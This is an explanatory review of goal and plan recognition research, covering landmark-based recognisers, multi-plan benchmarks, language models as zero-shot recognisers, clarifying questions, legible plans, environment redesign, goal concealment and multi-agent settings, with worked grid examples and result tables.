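The tests in *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) clearly show the effect of spread. The recogniser scores each goal and returns every goal within a chosen margin of the best score. The table shows its results in block words when the observer saw a tenth of the plan, or about two actions. The last column shows how often a random selection of the same number of words would include the true one.

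| Margin | Accuracy | Spread (of 20 words) | Correct share of returned words | Accuracy of a random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 1.05 | 38% | 5% |
| 10 points | 59% | 4.62 | 13% | 23% |
| 20 points | 86% | 8.92 | 10% | 45% |

The widest margin more than doubles the accuracy, but it leaves the observer with nine words to choose from. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many candidates the observer can act on. A guard who can cover three gates, for example, needs to know how often the true gate is among the top three.

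### How landmark recognition works

The recogniser in that test counts landmarks, the facts or actions that occur in every plan for a goal. Pereira and Meneguzzi (2016), in *Landmark-Based Plan Recognition*, published the first version. It works in three steps:

1. *Find the landmarks of each goal.* The program works backwards from the facts in the goal. If every action that could first make a fact true requires some other fact, that other fact is a possible landmark. To check it, the program removes all the actions that make it true and tests whether the agent could still reach the goal in the relaxed problem, where actions never make anything false. If not, it is a landmark.
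2. *Mark the landmarks that the agent has achieved.* A landmark counts as achieved if it was true at the start or if it is a precondition or positive effect of an observed action. Any landmarks that must come before it count too. If an agent can reach C only through A and B, seeing it at C is enough to mark all three.
3. *Score the goals.* The simplest score is the share of a goal's landmarks that the agent has achieved.

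The check in step 1 takes polynomial time, but finding every landmark is PSPACE-complete, so programs find only some of them. Finding more doesn't always help. *The More the Merrier?!* (2020) compared five extraction algorithms and concluded that the quality of the landmarks generally matters more than their number.

In an example from Pereira and colleagues, block D starts on B and E starts on A. The agent wants to build a tower that spells RED, BED or SAD from top to bottom. The observer sees the agent lift E off A and later put E on D. By then, the agent has achieved 6 of the 10 landmarks for RED, 5 of 10 for BED and 5 of 11 for SAD.

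Pereira and colleagues also propose two more refined scores. The *completion* score averages the share of landmarks achieved for each fact in the goal. For RED, the agent has achieved 1 of 1 landmarks for "R is clear", 3 of 3 for "E is on D", 1 of 3 for "R is on E" and 1 of 3 for "D is on the table", which average 0.67. The *uniqueness* score gives less weight to landmarks that belong to several goals. A landmark has a weight of 1 if it belongs to only one candidate goal and 1/3 if it belongs to all three.

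| Score | RED | BED | SAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple share | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Completion | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Uniqueness | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

RED ranks first on all three scores, but the second-placed word differs. In the tests, the completion score was often more accurate, and the uniqueness score returned fewer goals.

Four of RED's six achieved landmarks were true before the agent did anything. Wilken, Cohausz and colleagues (2023) argue in *Planning Landmark Based Goal Recognition Revisited* that a recogniser should ignore such landmarks, because they favour goals that have few others. Suppose two goals share four landmarks that are true at the start, and one needs two more while the other needs eight. Before the first observation, their scores are 0.67 and 0.33. Ignoring the initial landmarks starts both goals at 0. This change improved recognition in three sets of problems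 whose candidate goals contained different numbers of facts.

The main advantage of counting landmarks is speed. Pereira and colleagues' recogniser never took much more than 0.7 seconds, while Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method took over 1,000 seconds in several domains. Counting landmarks works less well when few actions are seen, because none of them may achieve a landmark. In logistics, with a tenth of the plan visible and a margin of 10 points, the landmark recogniser was 84 per cent accurate and returned 3.6 goals on average. The relaxed-plan method from 2009 was 99 per cent accurate and returned 3.0. It took 1.2 seconds, twice as long as the landmark recogniser, but most observers could accept the delay.

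### Landmarks and the agent's choice of plan

Every plan for a goal, optimal or not, contains all the goal's landmarks, so the agent's choice of plan should have little effect on that goal's score. *A Survey on Goal Recognition as Planning* (Meneguzzi and Pereira) lists landmark methods among the few that assume nothing about the agent's optimality. If the observer sees the whole plan, the true goal scores 1, and no other goal can score higher.

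Other goals can tie with it, however, depending on the plan. On the three-by-three grid, each goal has only two landmarks, the starting cell and the goal cell. If the agent goes to A by up-up-right-right, it passes through B and C, so A, B and C all score 1. If it goes right-up-right-up, only A scores 1. The recogniser's accuracy is 100 per cent on both plans, but its precision is 33 per cent on the first and 100 per cent on the second.

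With few observations on a grid, landmarks give very little information about the agent's goal. After the first move up, each of the four goals has one of its two landmarks achieved, so they tie, but the optimal goal set already excludes D.

In *Fact Probability Vector Based Goal Recognition*, Wilken, Cohausz and colleagues (2024) therefore consider every fact instead of only the landmarks. For each goal, they estimate the probability that a plan makes each fact true. A landmark has probability 1. If the six optimal plans for A are equally likely, the centre cell has probability 2/3 and the corner at (0,2) has probability 1/6. These probabilities form a profile of the goal, and the recogniser measures how much closer the observed facts have brought the agent to that profile. Observed facts with probability zero count against the goal.

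They report better precision than landmark counting, especially with few observations, but their recogniser again depends on how the agent chooses between plans. Their worked example assumes that the agent takes each of two optimal plans with probability 1/2. This assumption would mislead the observer if the agent always took the same one.

### A benchmark with five plans per goal

Meneguzzi and Pereira note that most researchers use variants of Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 problems, which come from planning competitions and are not necessarily realistic. The observed actions for each hidden goal are all sampled at random from a single plan, so these problems can't show how much the agent's choice of plan affects accuracy.

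*Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (Abdelwahed et al., February 2026) uses a top-k planner to generate five plans for each goal in the 2009 problems. It removes actions at random from each plan, then runs a landmark recogniser on each incomplete plan separately. The *version coverage score* is the share of the five plans from which the recogniser identifies the correct goal. In the paper's opening example, an agent is building a tower of four blocks and the observer sees half its actions. The recogniser identifies the tower from one of the five plans.

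The paper calls a recogniser *resilient* on a goal if its version coverage score reaches a chosen threshold. The table shows the average PPV, in per cent, for each number of plans the recogniser has to get right.

| Actions seen | At least 1 of 5 | At least 2 | At least 3 | At least 4 | All 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57 | 45 | 31 | 22 | 13 |
| 30% | 78 | 70 | 61 | 49 | 35 |
| 50% | 90 | 86 | 80 | 70 | 54 |
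| 70% | 95 | 93 | 90 | 87 | 77 |
| 100% | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 93 |

The paper also reports a PPV at a threshold of zero of 81 per cent with a tenth of the actions visible and 95 per cent with all of them. Requiring all five plans to be right lowers these figures to 13 and 93 per cent. A recogniser meets a threshold of zero even if it gets none of the five plans right, so the 81 per cent is hard to interpret and the fall from 57 to 13 per cent is a safer comparison.

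### Do the results show planner bias?

The paper concludes that the older test sets are biased towards the planners that produced them and that this affects even a state-of-the-art recogniser. The figures above don't establish this, because a stricter requirement lowers the score of any imperfect recogniser. One that is right half the time, regardless of the plan, would get all five right for only 3 per cent of goals.

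A fairer comparison uses the average over the five requirements. If a recogniser gets three of a goal's five plans right, it meets three of the five requirements, so this average is roughly its score on a single record. The paper's own comparison with the old test set uses the version of accuracy that counts correctly rejected goals:

| Actions seen | Old test set | New: at least 1 of 5 | New: all 5 | New: average over the five requirements |
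|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 89% | 76% | 82% |
| 50% | 95% | 98% | 91% | 96% |

The old score lies between the lowest and highest new scores and is very close to the new average. On a single record, then, the recogniser did about as well with the new plans as with the old ones. This is weak evidence against a large planner bias, because the paper gives old scores for only these two levels.

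The falling scores may also be due to the random removal of actions. Each of the five records lacks different actions, so the recogniser may fail on one because the agent followed an unusual plan or because the landmarks happened to be among the missing actions. Separating these causes would also require five random samples of the same plan. When the observer sees every action, only the plan differs between records, and PPV falls by just two points. This agrees with the theory, although landmark counting is also easiest with a complete record.

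The table also suggests that accuracy depends more on the goal than on the plan. With a tenth of the actions visible, the average PPV over the five requirements is 34 per cent. If the recogniser had a 34 per cent chance of being right on each record, independently of the others, it would get all five right for fewer than 1 goal in 200. The reported figure is 13 per cent, which means that some goals are easy to recognise whichever plan the agent follows. This calculation is approximate because it treats PPV as a simple success rate.

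The five plans may also be too similar to make a demanding test, since the plans closest to optimal often contain the same actions in a different order. The paper suggests trying a diverse planner next.

The test covered only a landmark recogniser, which in theory should be among the least sensitive to the choice of plan. The exact 2009 method would include the true goal in its answer for all five plans if they were optimal. Recognisers that learn from recorded plans, such as the neural network GRNet, seem more likely to learn patterns specific to one planner. A benchmark with several plans per goal would be most useful for testing these recognisers.

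### Language models as recognisers

Large language models are trained on many descriptions of how people stack blocks and deliver packages, so they might recognise goals without a planner or training specific to the task. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (May 2026) tested this with two commercial OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, and two models that anyone can download, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-9B.

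Each model received the planning domain, the initial state, the candidate goals and the observed actions. It had to score every goal, with the scores adding up to 1, list the highest-scoring goals and then explain its answer. The prompt contained no solved examples.

The problems came from four domains: block words, campus, *Driverlog* and *dock-worker robots*. In *Driverlog*, drivers and trucks deliver packages; in *dock-worker robots*, cranes and robots move containers. Each level of partial observation had 429 problems, and another 163 had complete plans. The problems had about 14 candidate goals on average. The table gives the results over all four domains.

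| Recogniser | Actions seen | Accuracy | Precision | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 10% | 45% | 39% | 1.3 |
| | 50% | 69% | 64% | 1.1 |
| | 100% | 99% | 89% | 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10% | 67% | 28% | 4.9 |
| | 50% | 77% | 54% | 2.7 |
| | 100% | 97% | 94% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10% | 47% | 15% | 4.6 |
| | 50% | 45% | 32% | 1.7 |
| | 100% | 79% | 66% | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 44% | 16% | 4.1 |
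| | 50% | 36% | 23% | 2.0 |
| | 100% | 45% | 32% | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 10% | 3% | 3% | 0.1 |
| | 50% | 7% | 6% | 0.1 |
| | 100% | 25% | 24% | 0.3 |

With a tenth of the actions visible, GPT-OSS-20B was more accurate than landmark counting, but it returned almost four times as many goals. An observer who had to pick one goal would have done better with landmark counting. A landmark recogniser can also return more goals if its user widens the margin. In block words, GPT-OSS-20B was 63 per cent accurate and returned 6.6 words on average. Pereira and colleagues' recogniser was 59 per cent accurate when it returned 4.6 words and 86 per cent accurate when it returned 8.9. GPT-OSS-20B was therefore probably more accurate because it returned more goals.

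When the recognisers saw complete plans, GPT-OSS-20B had the highest precision. The landmark recogniser should have been 100 per cent accurate on these plans, since the true goal always scores 1, but it missed the true goal in two of the 28 problems with dock-worker robots. Its implementation must therefore differ from the definition.

GPT-4o's accuracy was the same with a tenth of the plan as with all of it, and the paper describes it as unable to use additional evidence. This is a little harsh, because its spread fell from 4.1 to 1.8 over the same range, so it kept the true goal just as often in a set less than half the size. The criticism is fair in the hardest domain, dock-worker robots, where GPT-4o, given complete plans, returned 1.9 of about 7 goals and included the true one in 25 per cent of cases, no better than a random selection.

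### What went wrong in the models' answers

In block words, GPT-4o's explanations often contradicted its scores. In one problem, the agent had put down block D, and GPT-4o gave all the candidates equal scores on the grounds that none of them mentioned D, although several did. GPT-5.4's explanations showed better reasoning about the missing actions, but it tended to settle on one goal too early. In one case, it was given every action of the plan and still worked out the wrong tower of ten blocks.

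GPT-OSS-20B usually worked out which facts would be true after the observed actions and compared them with each goal. This is sensible when the plan is complete, but when actions were missing, the model sometimes mistook a partly built tower for the finished one. Qwen 3.5-9B often returned nothing, so its spread is below 1. The models also gave less weight to candidates in the middle of the list, and GPT-4o tended to favour the first one.

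Some of these failures may come from the prompt, which does not mention that the record can have gaps. An agent recorded as picking up two blocks in a row without putting one down seems to have done something impossible. Qwen 3.5-9B sometimes refused to answer for this reason, and GPT-OSS-20B once gave every goal the same score. A person given the same instructions might also have been confused.

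The prompt also asks for the scores before the explanation. The paper presents this as a way to stop the explanation from swaying the scores, but it means the explanation may have little to do with how the model chose them. The order may also have put some models at a disadvantage. GPT-OSS-20B produced between 6,800 and 11,200 tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem on average, which left plenty of room to work through the actions before answering. GPT-4o produced about 900 and GPT-5.4 about 1,200, and the list of scores and the explanation probably took up most of that. More text does not guarantee success, since Qwen 3.5-9B produced even more than GPT-OSS-20B. Still, GPT-5.4's results may reflect how little it reasoned before scoring more than what it could do.

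Much stronger models have appeared since these tests, so the figures no longer show what language models can do. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) suggests a way to make a given model more accurate. It uses 600 questions about what people in a household believe or want, based on long sequences of their actions. Its method runs the actions through a symbolic program to check the state of the household, which brings the model close to human accuracy without extra calls to it. GPT-5.4's error with its ten-block tower was also a failure to keep track of the state.

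In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a person and a robot build something together, but the robot doesn't know exactly what the person wants to build. A language model first predicts what the person would do under each candidate goal, then compares these predictions with what the person has done to give each goal a probability. The model replaces the planner in Ramírez and Geffner's method. It could predict habits that plan costs don't capture, but its predicted actions aren't guaranteed to be possible or to lead to the goal.

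## Can the ambiguity be reduced by asking, by acting clearly or by changing the environment?

A better recogniser can't always resolve the ambiguity. In the small grid, once the observer has seen the moves (0,0)→(0,1) and (1,2)→(2,2), the corner route and the centre route to A fit equally well, and only new information can separate them. The observer can ask the agent for that information, or the agent can provide it unasked by choosing a plan that is easy to recognise. Whoever controls the environment can also change it so that fewer plans look alike.

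### Asking the agent

On the grid, asking "Are you going through the centre?" is enough to resolve the ambiguity. Other tasks leave far more possibilities. In *Sequential Plan Recognition*, Mirsky, Stern and colleagues (2016) studied students in a virtual chemistry laboratory who had to find out which of four substances react. A student can mix the substances in pairs or put all four in one flask, and pouring two of them together fits both strategies. Students also explore and make mistakes, so any action may belong to a failed attempt. After seven actions, the recogniser had an average of 11,759 hypotheses.

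Each hypothesis is a set of plans from a plan library that together explain all the observations, with one plan for each goal the student might be pursuing. The plans can be incomplete, with later steps left open. Asking students to describe everything they intend would take too long and lead to errors. Asking whether one whole hypothesis is correct would usually get a "no", which would rule out that hypothesis but leave the other 11,758. The observer therefore asks about one plan at a time, and that plan may appear in many hypotheses.

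Answers are harder to use when some of the hypotheses are incomplete plans. Suppose the observer has four hypotheses about Alice: coffee with the order of the steps still open, coffee with the mug first, coffee with the grinding first, and juice. The observer asks whether she is making coffee with the mug first. If she says yes, the observer can rule out grinding first and juice, but not the open plan, because she can still complete it by taking the mug first. If she says no, the observer can rule out only the mug-first hypothesis.

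In general, a "yes" keeps every hypothesis that includes a plan the agent could complete in a way that also completes the plan in the question. A "no" removes every hypothesis that includes the plan in the question or a more detailed version of it. If the answers are true and the correct hypothesis is in the initial set, this procedure never removes it. The questions stop when one hypothesis remains or no plan is left to ask about.

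Mirsky and colleagues compare three ways of choosing the next question. The observer can ask about a plan from the most probable hypothesis, or about the plan with the highest total probability across all hypotheses. The second choice can waste a question, because confirming a plan that was almost certain tells the observer very little. The third way is to choose the plan t that minimises the expected uncertainty after the answer,

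P(t) × H(yes) + (1 − P(t)) × H(no).

P(t) is the probability of a "yes", and H is the entropy of the hypotheses that remain after each answer. For n equally likely hypotheses, the entropy is log₂ n bits. After the first move up on the grid, six optimal plans remain: three for A, two for C and one for B. If they are equally likely, asking "Are you going to A?" leaves three plans whatever the answer, so the remaining entropy is 1.58 bits. Asking about one particular plan leaves five plans with probability 5/6 and one plan otherwise, so the expected entropy is 1.93 bits.

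They tested the policies on 35 logs from the chemistry laboratory and 100 simulated problems. The table shows the average number of questions before the set of hypotheses stopped shrinking.

| Actions seen | Chemistry: hypotheses | Questions by entropy | Questions at random | Simulated: hypotheses | Questions by entropy | Questions at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19 | 7.6 | 9.5 | 12 | 7.3 | 7.9 |
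| 5 | 363 | 13.4 | 24.0 | 28 | 15.6 | 18.4 |
| 7 | 11,759 | 18.3 | 27.8 | 25 | 18.4 | 28.7 |

Halving 11,759 hypotheses with every question would take about 14 questions, so 18.3 is a good result. The simulated problems look much worse, with 18.4 questions for 25 hypotheses. About 30 per cent of those hypotheses remained because no question could separate them. The procedure still has to ask about every plan they contain before it stops, so many of the later questions probably eliminated no hypotheses.

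No student had to answer these questions, because experts had labelled each log with the correct hypothesis and the answers could be worked out from the labels. Eighteen interruptions after seven actions would be intolerable in a real class, and Mirsky and colleagues accept that an observer can ask only a few questions in practice. The entropy policy was significantly ahead of the others for the first five questions.

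Asking also works only if the agent will answer, understands the question and tells the truth. One false answer can remove the correct hypothesis, and the procedure cannot restore it.

### Legible and predictable behaviour

An agent that wants the observer to understand it can choose actions that are easier to interpret. Behaviour is *legible* if it makes the goal clear early, and *predictable* if someone who already knows the goal can tell what the agent will do next. When a household robot picks up a knife, legible behaviour helps a person see that it is about to slice vegetables, and predictable behaviour helps them see which vegetable it will slice first.

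Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, define the *t-predictability* of a plan a₁, …, a_T as the probability that an observer who knows the starting state S and the goal G, and has seen the first t actions, correctly infers all the rest:

P_t = P(a_{t+1}, …, a_T | S, G, a₁, …, a_t).

Legibility reverses the roles that goal and plan have in predictability, since it concerns the probability of a goal given the actions so far, P(G | S, a₁, …, a_t). Legibility and predictability can conflict, as they do for an agent heading for A on the small grid. In the table, the observer sees the first two moves, the four goals have equal priors, and all optimal plans for a goal are equally likely.

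| First two moves | Probability of A if the goal is unknown | Optimal completions if A is known | 2-predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| up-up | 1/9 | 1 | 1 |
| up-right | 1/2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| right-up | 1/2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| right-right | 1/7 | 1 | 1 |

If the agent goes up twice, a partner who knows the goal can predict exactly what comes next, but to anyone else the agent appears to be heading for B. Going through the centre is better if the partner still has to work out the goal.

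Fisac and colleagues do not restrict the observer to optimal plans. They assume that people expect a robot to choose plans by the same exponential rule that Ramírez and Geffner use. The t-predictability is then

P_t = exp(−β × cost of the rest) / Σ exp(−β × cost of each possible rest).

The cost of the first t actions cancels out of P_t, so a planner that maximises P_t can choose needlessly costly initial actions if they make the remaining ones easier to predict. When t is 0, nothing cancels and the most predictable plan is an optimal one.

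In one example, a robot has to visit five numbered targets. The shortest route starts at target 5 and probably continues to 4, but the order of the other three is hard to guess. Starting at target 1 makes the route longer, but almost anyone will expect 2, 3, 4 and 5 to follow.

### How people respond to predictable robots

In an online experiment, 200 people watched robots visit the first zero, one or two of their five or six targets and then guessed the order of the rest. Each person saw three robots, one maximising predictability for t = 0, one for t = 1 and one for t = 2. The model's predicted success rates correlated with people's actual rates at 0.87.

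People guessed best when t equalled the number of visits they had seen, although after two visits the difference between the t = 1 and t = 2 robots was not significant. The experiment used 15 of 270 layouts, chosen partly because the model predicted large gains for them, so the benefit on an ordinary layout is probably smaller.

After seeing two visits, participants predicted the t = 2 robot best, but they liked the t = 1 robot just as much, and many found the t = 2 robot's first moves confusing. One person who had seen fewer than two visits wrote that the t = 2 robot "almost seemed like it was trying to trip me up on purpose". Fisac and colleagues suggest maximising a weighted combination of predictability at several values of t.

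They also tested the idea in person with 14 people. A robot switched off five power sources in turn, and the participant had to steer a second, smaller robot to the third, fourth and fifth sources before the first robot reached them. Participants succeeded significantly more often when the first robot maximised 1-predictability than when it took the shortest route, and 12 of the 14 preferred working with it. This experiment is better evidence of usefulness than the guessing task, because participants had to act on their predictions.

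### Legible plans from a standard planner

Producing legible plans usually requires a special planner, but Persiani and Hellström show how to do it with a standard one. A diverse planner first generates up to 200 different plans for the agent's true goal. For every initial part of each plan, a goal recogniser calculates how probable each candidate goal would seem to an observer. The program averages the resulting legibility scores over each plan, subtracts a penalty γ for each unit of the plan's cost, and picks the plan with the highest total.

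The recogniser uses the observer's model of the task, which may differ from the agent's. In one example, a rescue robot crosses a building while a commander follows its position on a map that shows no obstacles. The most legible route keeps away from every room except the robot's destination, even though it crosses rubble that isn't on the map. This route makes the destination clear to the commander, but the rubble makes it harder for the robot than it looks on the map.

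The method was tested on ten problems from each of nine domains, with four candidate goals per problem. The table shows the chosen plans' scores relative to those of optimal plans, so a legibility of 1.43 means the chosen plans scored 43 per cent higher.

| Domain | No penalty: legibility | No penalty: cost | γ = 0.01: legibility | γ = 0.01: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
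| Blocks | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| Kitchen | 1.43 | 1.26 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Campus | 1.32 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Easy IPC-grid | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Intrusion detection | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the campus domain, a tenth more effort made the goal much clearer. In the blocks domain, the agent could raise its score by repeating loops, and without a penalty its plans took six times as much effort as necessary. In the easy IPC-grid problems, even the plans made with the penalty took 22 per cent more effort, with no measurable gain.

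The benefit also depends on how much the observer sees. With no penalty, when the observer missed 80 per cent of the actions and their details, the gain fell from 3.08 to 1.15 in logistics but rose from 1.00 to 1.16 in intrusion detection. Persiani and Hellström found it hard to predict whether the gain would rise or fall in a given domain. No people took part in these tests, so the scores show only that the plans were clearer to the recogniser that helped to choose them.

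To act clearly, an agent must be willing to accept a less efficient plan and must know which goals the observer is considering. Going through the centre separates A from B and D, but it would be a poor choice if C were the only other candidate.

### Changing the environment

Changing the environment does not require the agent's cooperation. In *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) ask how long an optimal agent can act before its goal becomes clear, and how to shorten that time by changing the environment. Their example is an airport hall modeled as a five-by-five grid. Passengers enter in the middle of one side and walk to a domestic gate in one far corner or an international gate in the other. A passenger can walk four steps straight ahead without revealing the destination. A single barrier directly in front of the entrance forces everyone to turn left or right at once,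 without lengthening either route.

A sequence of actions is *non-distinctive* if it begins optimal plans for at least two different goals. The *worst-case distinctiveness* (wcd) of an environment is the length of its longest non-distinctive sequence. Despite the name, a high value means that agents are hard to tell apart. The wcd is 4 for the airport hall, and the barrier lowers it to 0.

The wcd of the small grid is 3. Any optimal plan for C, followed by a move right, is an optimal plan for A, so an agent that has reached C may still be on its way to A. Removing the move (1,2)→(2,2) lowers the wcd to 2. A's three optimal plans through (2,1) remain, so no goal takes more moves to reach. The removal also helps an observer who knows the goal is A and wants to know the route, because two of A's optimal plans can now share only their first move, where before they could share their first two.

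No further removal can bring the wcd down to 1 without making some goal take more moves to reach. An agent going to B has to start by moving up twice, and one going to D by moving right twice. Plans for A and C would have to avoid both of these starts, so both would pass through the centre after two moves, and an agent there could still be going to either goal.

If the observer has a complete record longer than the wcd, the optimal goal set contains at most one goal. This guarantee no longer holds if the record has gaps. A later survey by Keren, Gal and Karpas, also called *Goal Recognition Design* (2020), describes a version of the airport hall where sensors cover only part of the floor. Even with the barrier in place, a passenger can take one step before revealing the goal, and an extra sensor beside the entrance is needed to bring the wcd back to 0.

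### Computing and reducing the wcd

The wcd can be computed by extending paths from the initial state one action at a time and dropping each path once it fits only one goal, but this is slow because it requires calling a planner for every path. Keren and colleagues instead turn the question into an ordinary planning problem for each pair of goals. Two imaginary agents start together, one for each goal. As long as they do the same thing, each joint action costs 2c − ε, slightly less than the 2c for two separate actions. At some point they split up, at no cost, and each continues alone.

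A planner that minimises total cost keeps the two agents together for as long as possible. If ε is small enough, the discount never outweighs the extra cost of a detour, so both agents still follow optimal plans. When every action costs 1, any ε less than 1 divided by the optimal cost of the second most expensive goal is small enough.

That goal is C on the small grid, which takes 3 moves to reach, so ε can be 0.1. Separate trips to A and C take 4 + 3 = 7 moves. If the agents share three moves, the total drops by 3ε to 6.7, the minimum, so the wcd for this pair is 3. The wcd of the environment is the highest value for any pair, and with four goals there are six pairs to check. On the test problems, average times across domains ranged from 0.4 to 27.5 seconds for this method and from 7.4 to 59.6 seconds for extending paths.

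To reduce the wcd, the program tries removing actions, first one at a time and then in larger sets. It considers only actions from the two plans that produced the current wcd, because the wcd can't fall while both plans remain possible. It also rejects any removal that raises a goal's cost. Suppose the planner sends both agents up-up-right on the grid, and the one heading for A then moves right again. Removing either of the first two moves would raise B's cost. Removing the third changes nothing, because C has other optimal plans that lead on to A. Removing the fourth lowers the wcd to 2.

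The table shows what this search achieved in 30 minutes per problem on environments from Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 domains.

| Domain | Problems | Search finished | wcd reduced | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation | 94 | 95% | 21% | 3.45 |
| IPC-grid+ | 163 | 85% | 47% | 3.36 |
| Logistics | 220 | 86% | 14% | 3.46 |
| Block words | 233 | 63% | 9% | 1 |

Removing a single move was sometimes enough to lower the wcd from 4 to 0. In most environments, though, the search found no improvement, and in grid navigation a lack of time was rarely the reason. Agents with different goals often have to start in the same way.

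In *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign*, Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo (2024) speed up the search by listing the optimal plans first. Their program can then find the wcd by comparing the beginnings of the plans, without calling a planner again after each removal. On the grid problems that both methods improved, their method took 8 seconds on average, compared with 345 for the 2014 method. On problems with very many optimal plans, the program spent all its time listing them. It improved only about 16 per cent of 300 environments within 15 minutes.

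They also use a stricter measure, which Mirsky and others proposed in 2019. It is the longest beginning that any two optimal plans share, even if both lead to the same goal. In the airport hall, one barrier makes the goal clear from the first step, but the passenger can still choose between several routes to the gate. Three removals make the route clear as well, because they leave one optimal plan for each gate.

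### Which agents the design works for

The wcd guarantee assumes that agents act optimally, and it weakens quickly when they don't. In the survey's example, a passenger heading for the domestic gate is willing to take four extra steps. This passenger can follow an optimal route to the international gate and then cross the hall, so the single barrier no longer ensures early recognition, and the airport would need a longer one.

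Chance can have a similar effect, because if people reach the cell they intended only 80 per cent of the time, a step to the right may be an accident. The survey describes work by Wayllace and colleagues that extended the method to such environments and proposed a measure that weights goals by their priors. On the small grid, only A and C can look alike for three moves, so if hardly anyone goes to C, the wcd overstates how ambiguous the environment usually is.

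People also depart from optimal plans in regular ways, such as by overvaluing immediate rewards. Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, train a neural network to predict the wcd from a description of the environment and a model of the agent's behaviour. That model can also be a network, trained on records of what people did. A search program then uses the predictions to choose changes to the environment, which can include blocking open cells and opening blocked ones. They report that in experiments their designs made people's goals easier to recognise.

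Their version of the wcd assumes that the agent model gives one path for each goal, and it counts the opening moves that the paths share. The count can miss ambiguity when several paths are equally good. If the model's path to A is right-right-up-up and its path to C is up-up-right, the count for this pair is 0, although an agent with no preference among optimal routes can keep the two goals indistinguishable for three moves.

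Some methods let the observer intervene while the agent is acting. According to the survey, Bisson and colleagues (2011) change a feature of the environment to provoke an opponent into a revealing reaction, and choose the change that should reduce uncertainty the most. The method doesn't rely on the opponent's honesty, but the observer has to know how the opponent will react.

### Using the same measures to stay ambiguous

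An agent that wants privacy can use the same calculations to increase the ambiguity. *Privacy Preserving Plans in Partially Observable Environments* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2016) describes agents that hide their goal by following paths that could lead to several goals. The planning problem with two imaginary agents produces such a path because it finds the longest route that the true goal shares with a decoy.

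On the small grid, an agent heading for A hides its goal best by moving up-up-right-right, which keeps B and C possible for two moves and C for a third. The right-right-up-up route rules out B after one move, C after two and D after three. Both routes take four moves, so hiding the goal longer doesn't lengthen the route. But if the observer already knows the goal and the agent wants to hide its route, it should start with up-right, which leaves two optimal completions instead of one.

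*A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) treats clarity and concealment as two settings of one planning problem. The plan must produce observations that fit at most a given number of goals to be clear, or at least a given number to conceal the agent's goal.

A designer can also change the environment to protect privacy. A high wcd is not enough for this, because it means only that some agent can stay ambiguous. In the airport hall, the wcd is 4, but a passenger who steps left first reveals the goal immediately. Pozanco and colleagues therefore measure how long an agent is guaranteed to stay ambiguous, whichever optimal plan it follows. In the original hall, this is 0 steps. Removing four actions forces everyone to walk straight ahead, which raises it to 4.

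Conversely, a design that makes goals clear means an agent must take a longer route to hide its goal. Once the move (1,2)→(2,2) is removed, an agent that goes up-up-right and then on to A needs six moves instead of four. An agent will do this only if misleading the observer is worth two extra moves to it, and an observer who suspects deception can no longer treat the route as evidence of an optimal plan.

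## How does recognising intentions among several agents differ?

Researchers who study several agents at once often call the task intention recognition, but they don't agree on what an intention is. Han and Pereira (2013), in *State-of-the-Art of Intention Recognition and its use in Decision Making*, describe plan recognition as intention recognition that also finds the plan, so an intention is much the same as a goal. Ang, Chan and colleagues (2017), in *Game-theoretic Goal Recognition Models with Applications to Security Domains*, instead call intent recognition a more general form of goal recognition. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses "intention" for something much smaller, such as a teammate's next subtask of picking up an onion in a cooking game. Zhang, Zeng and Chen (2021), in *Intention Recognition for Multiple Agents*, define an intention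 as a course of action an agent has committed to.

"Multi-agent" is also ambiguous. Zhang, Zeng and Chen distinguish an outsider who watches several agents from an agent that must infer the others' intentions while pursuing its own task. An analyst reviewing drone footage is an outsider, but a robot sharing a kitchen with two cooks is not, because the cooks may change their plans when the robot gets in their way.

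If an author uses "intention" to mean "goal" and the observer watches one agent from outside, the single-agent methods apply unchanged. The task changes when several agents affect one another.

### An optimal plan depends on what the others do

Suppose the observer of the small grid sees the agent's first move, (0,0)→(1,0). With β = 1 and equal priors, the cost-difference formula favours D, which lies straight ahead. Now suppose a second agent stands on (0,1). The table gives the probability of each goal in three situations.

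| Cell (0,1) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Blocked the whole time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Blocked for one step, and waiting costs 1 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

If the second agent never moves, every plan for every goal must start with a move right, so seeing that move gives no evidence about the goal. An observer who overlooks the second agent will almost rule out B for no reason. If the second agent is about to leave, an agent heading for B would do better to wait a step and then go straight up, so moving right is again evidence against B.

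To interpret one agent's move, the observer has to predict the other agent's. If each agent chooses its route with the other in mind, neither has an optimal plan until the other's plan is settled. The usual answer in game theory is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of plans in which no agent could do better by changing only its own plan.

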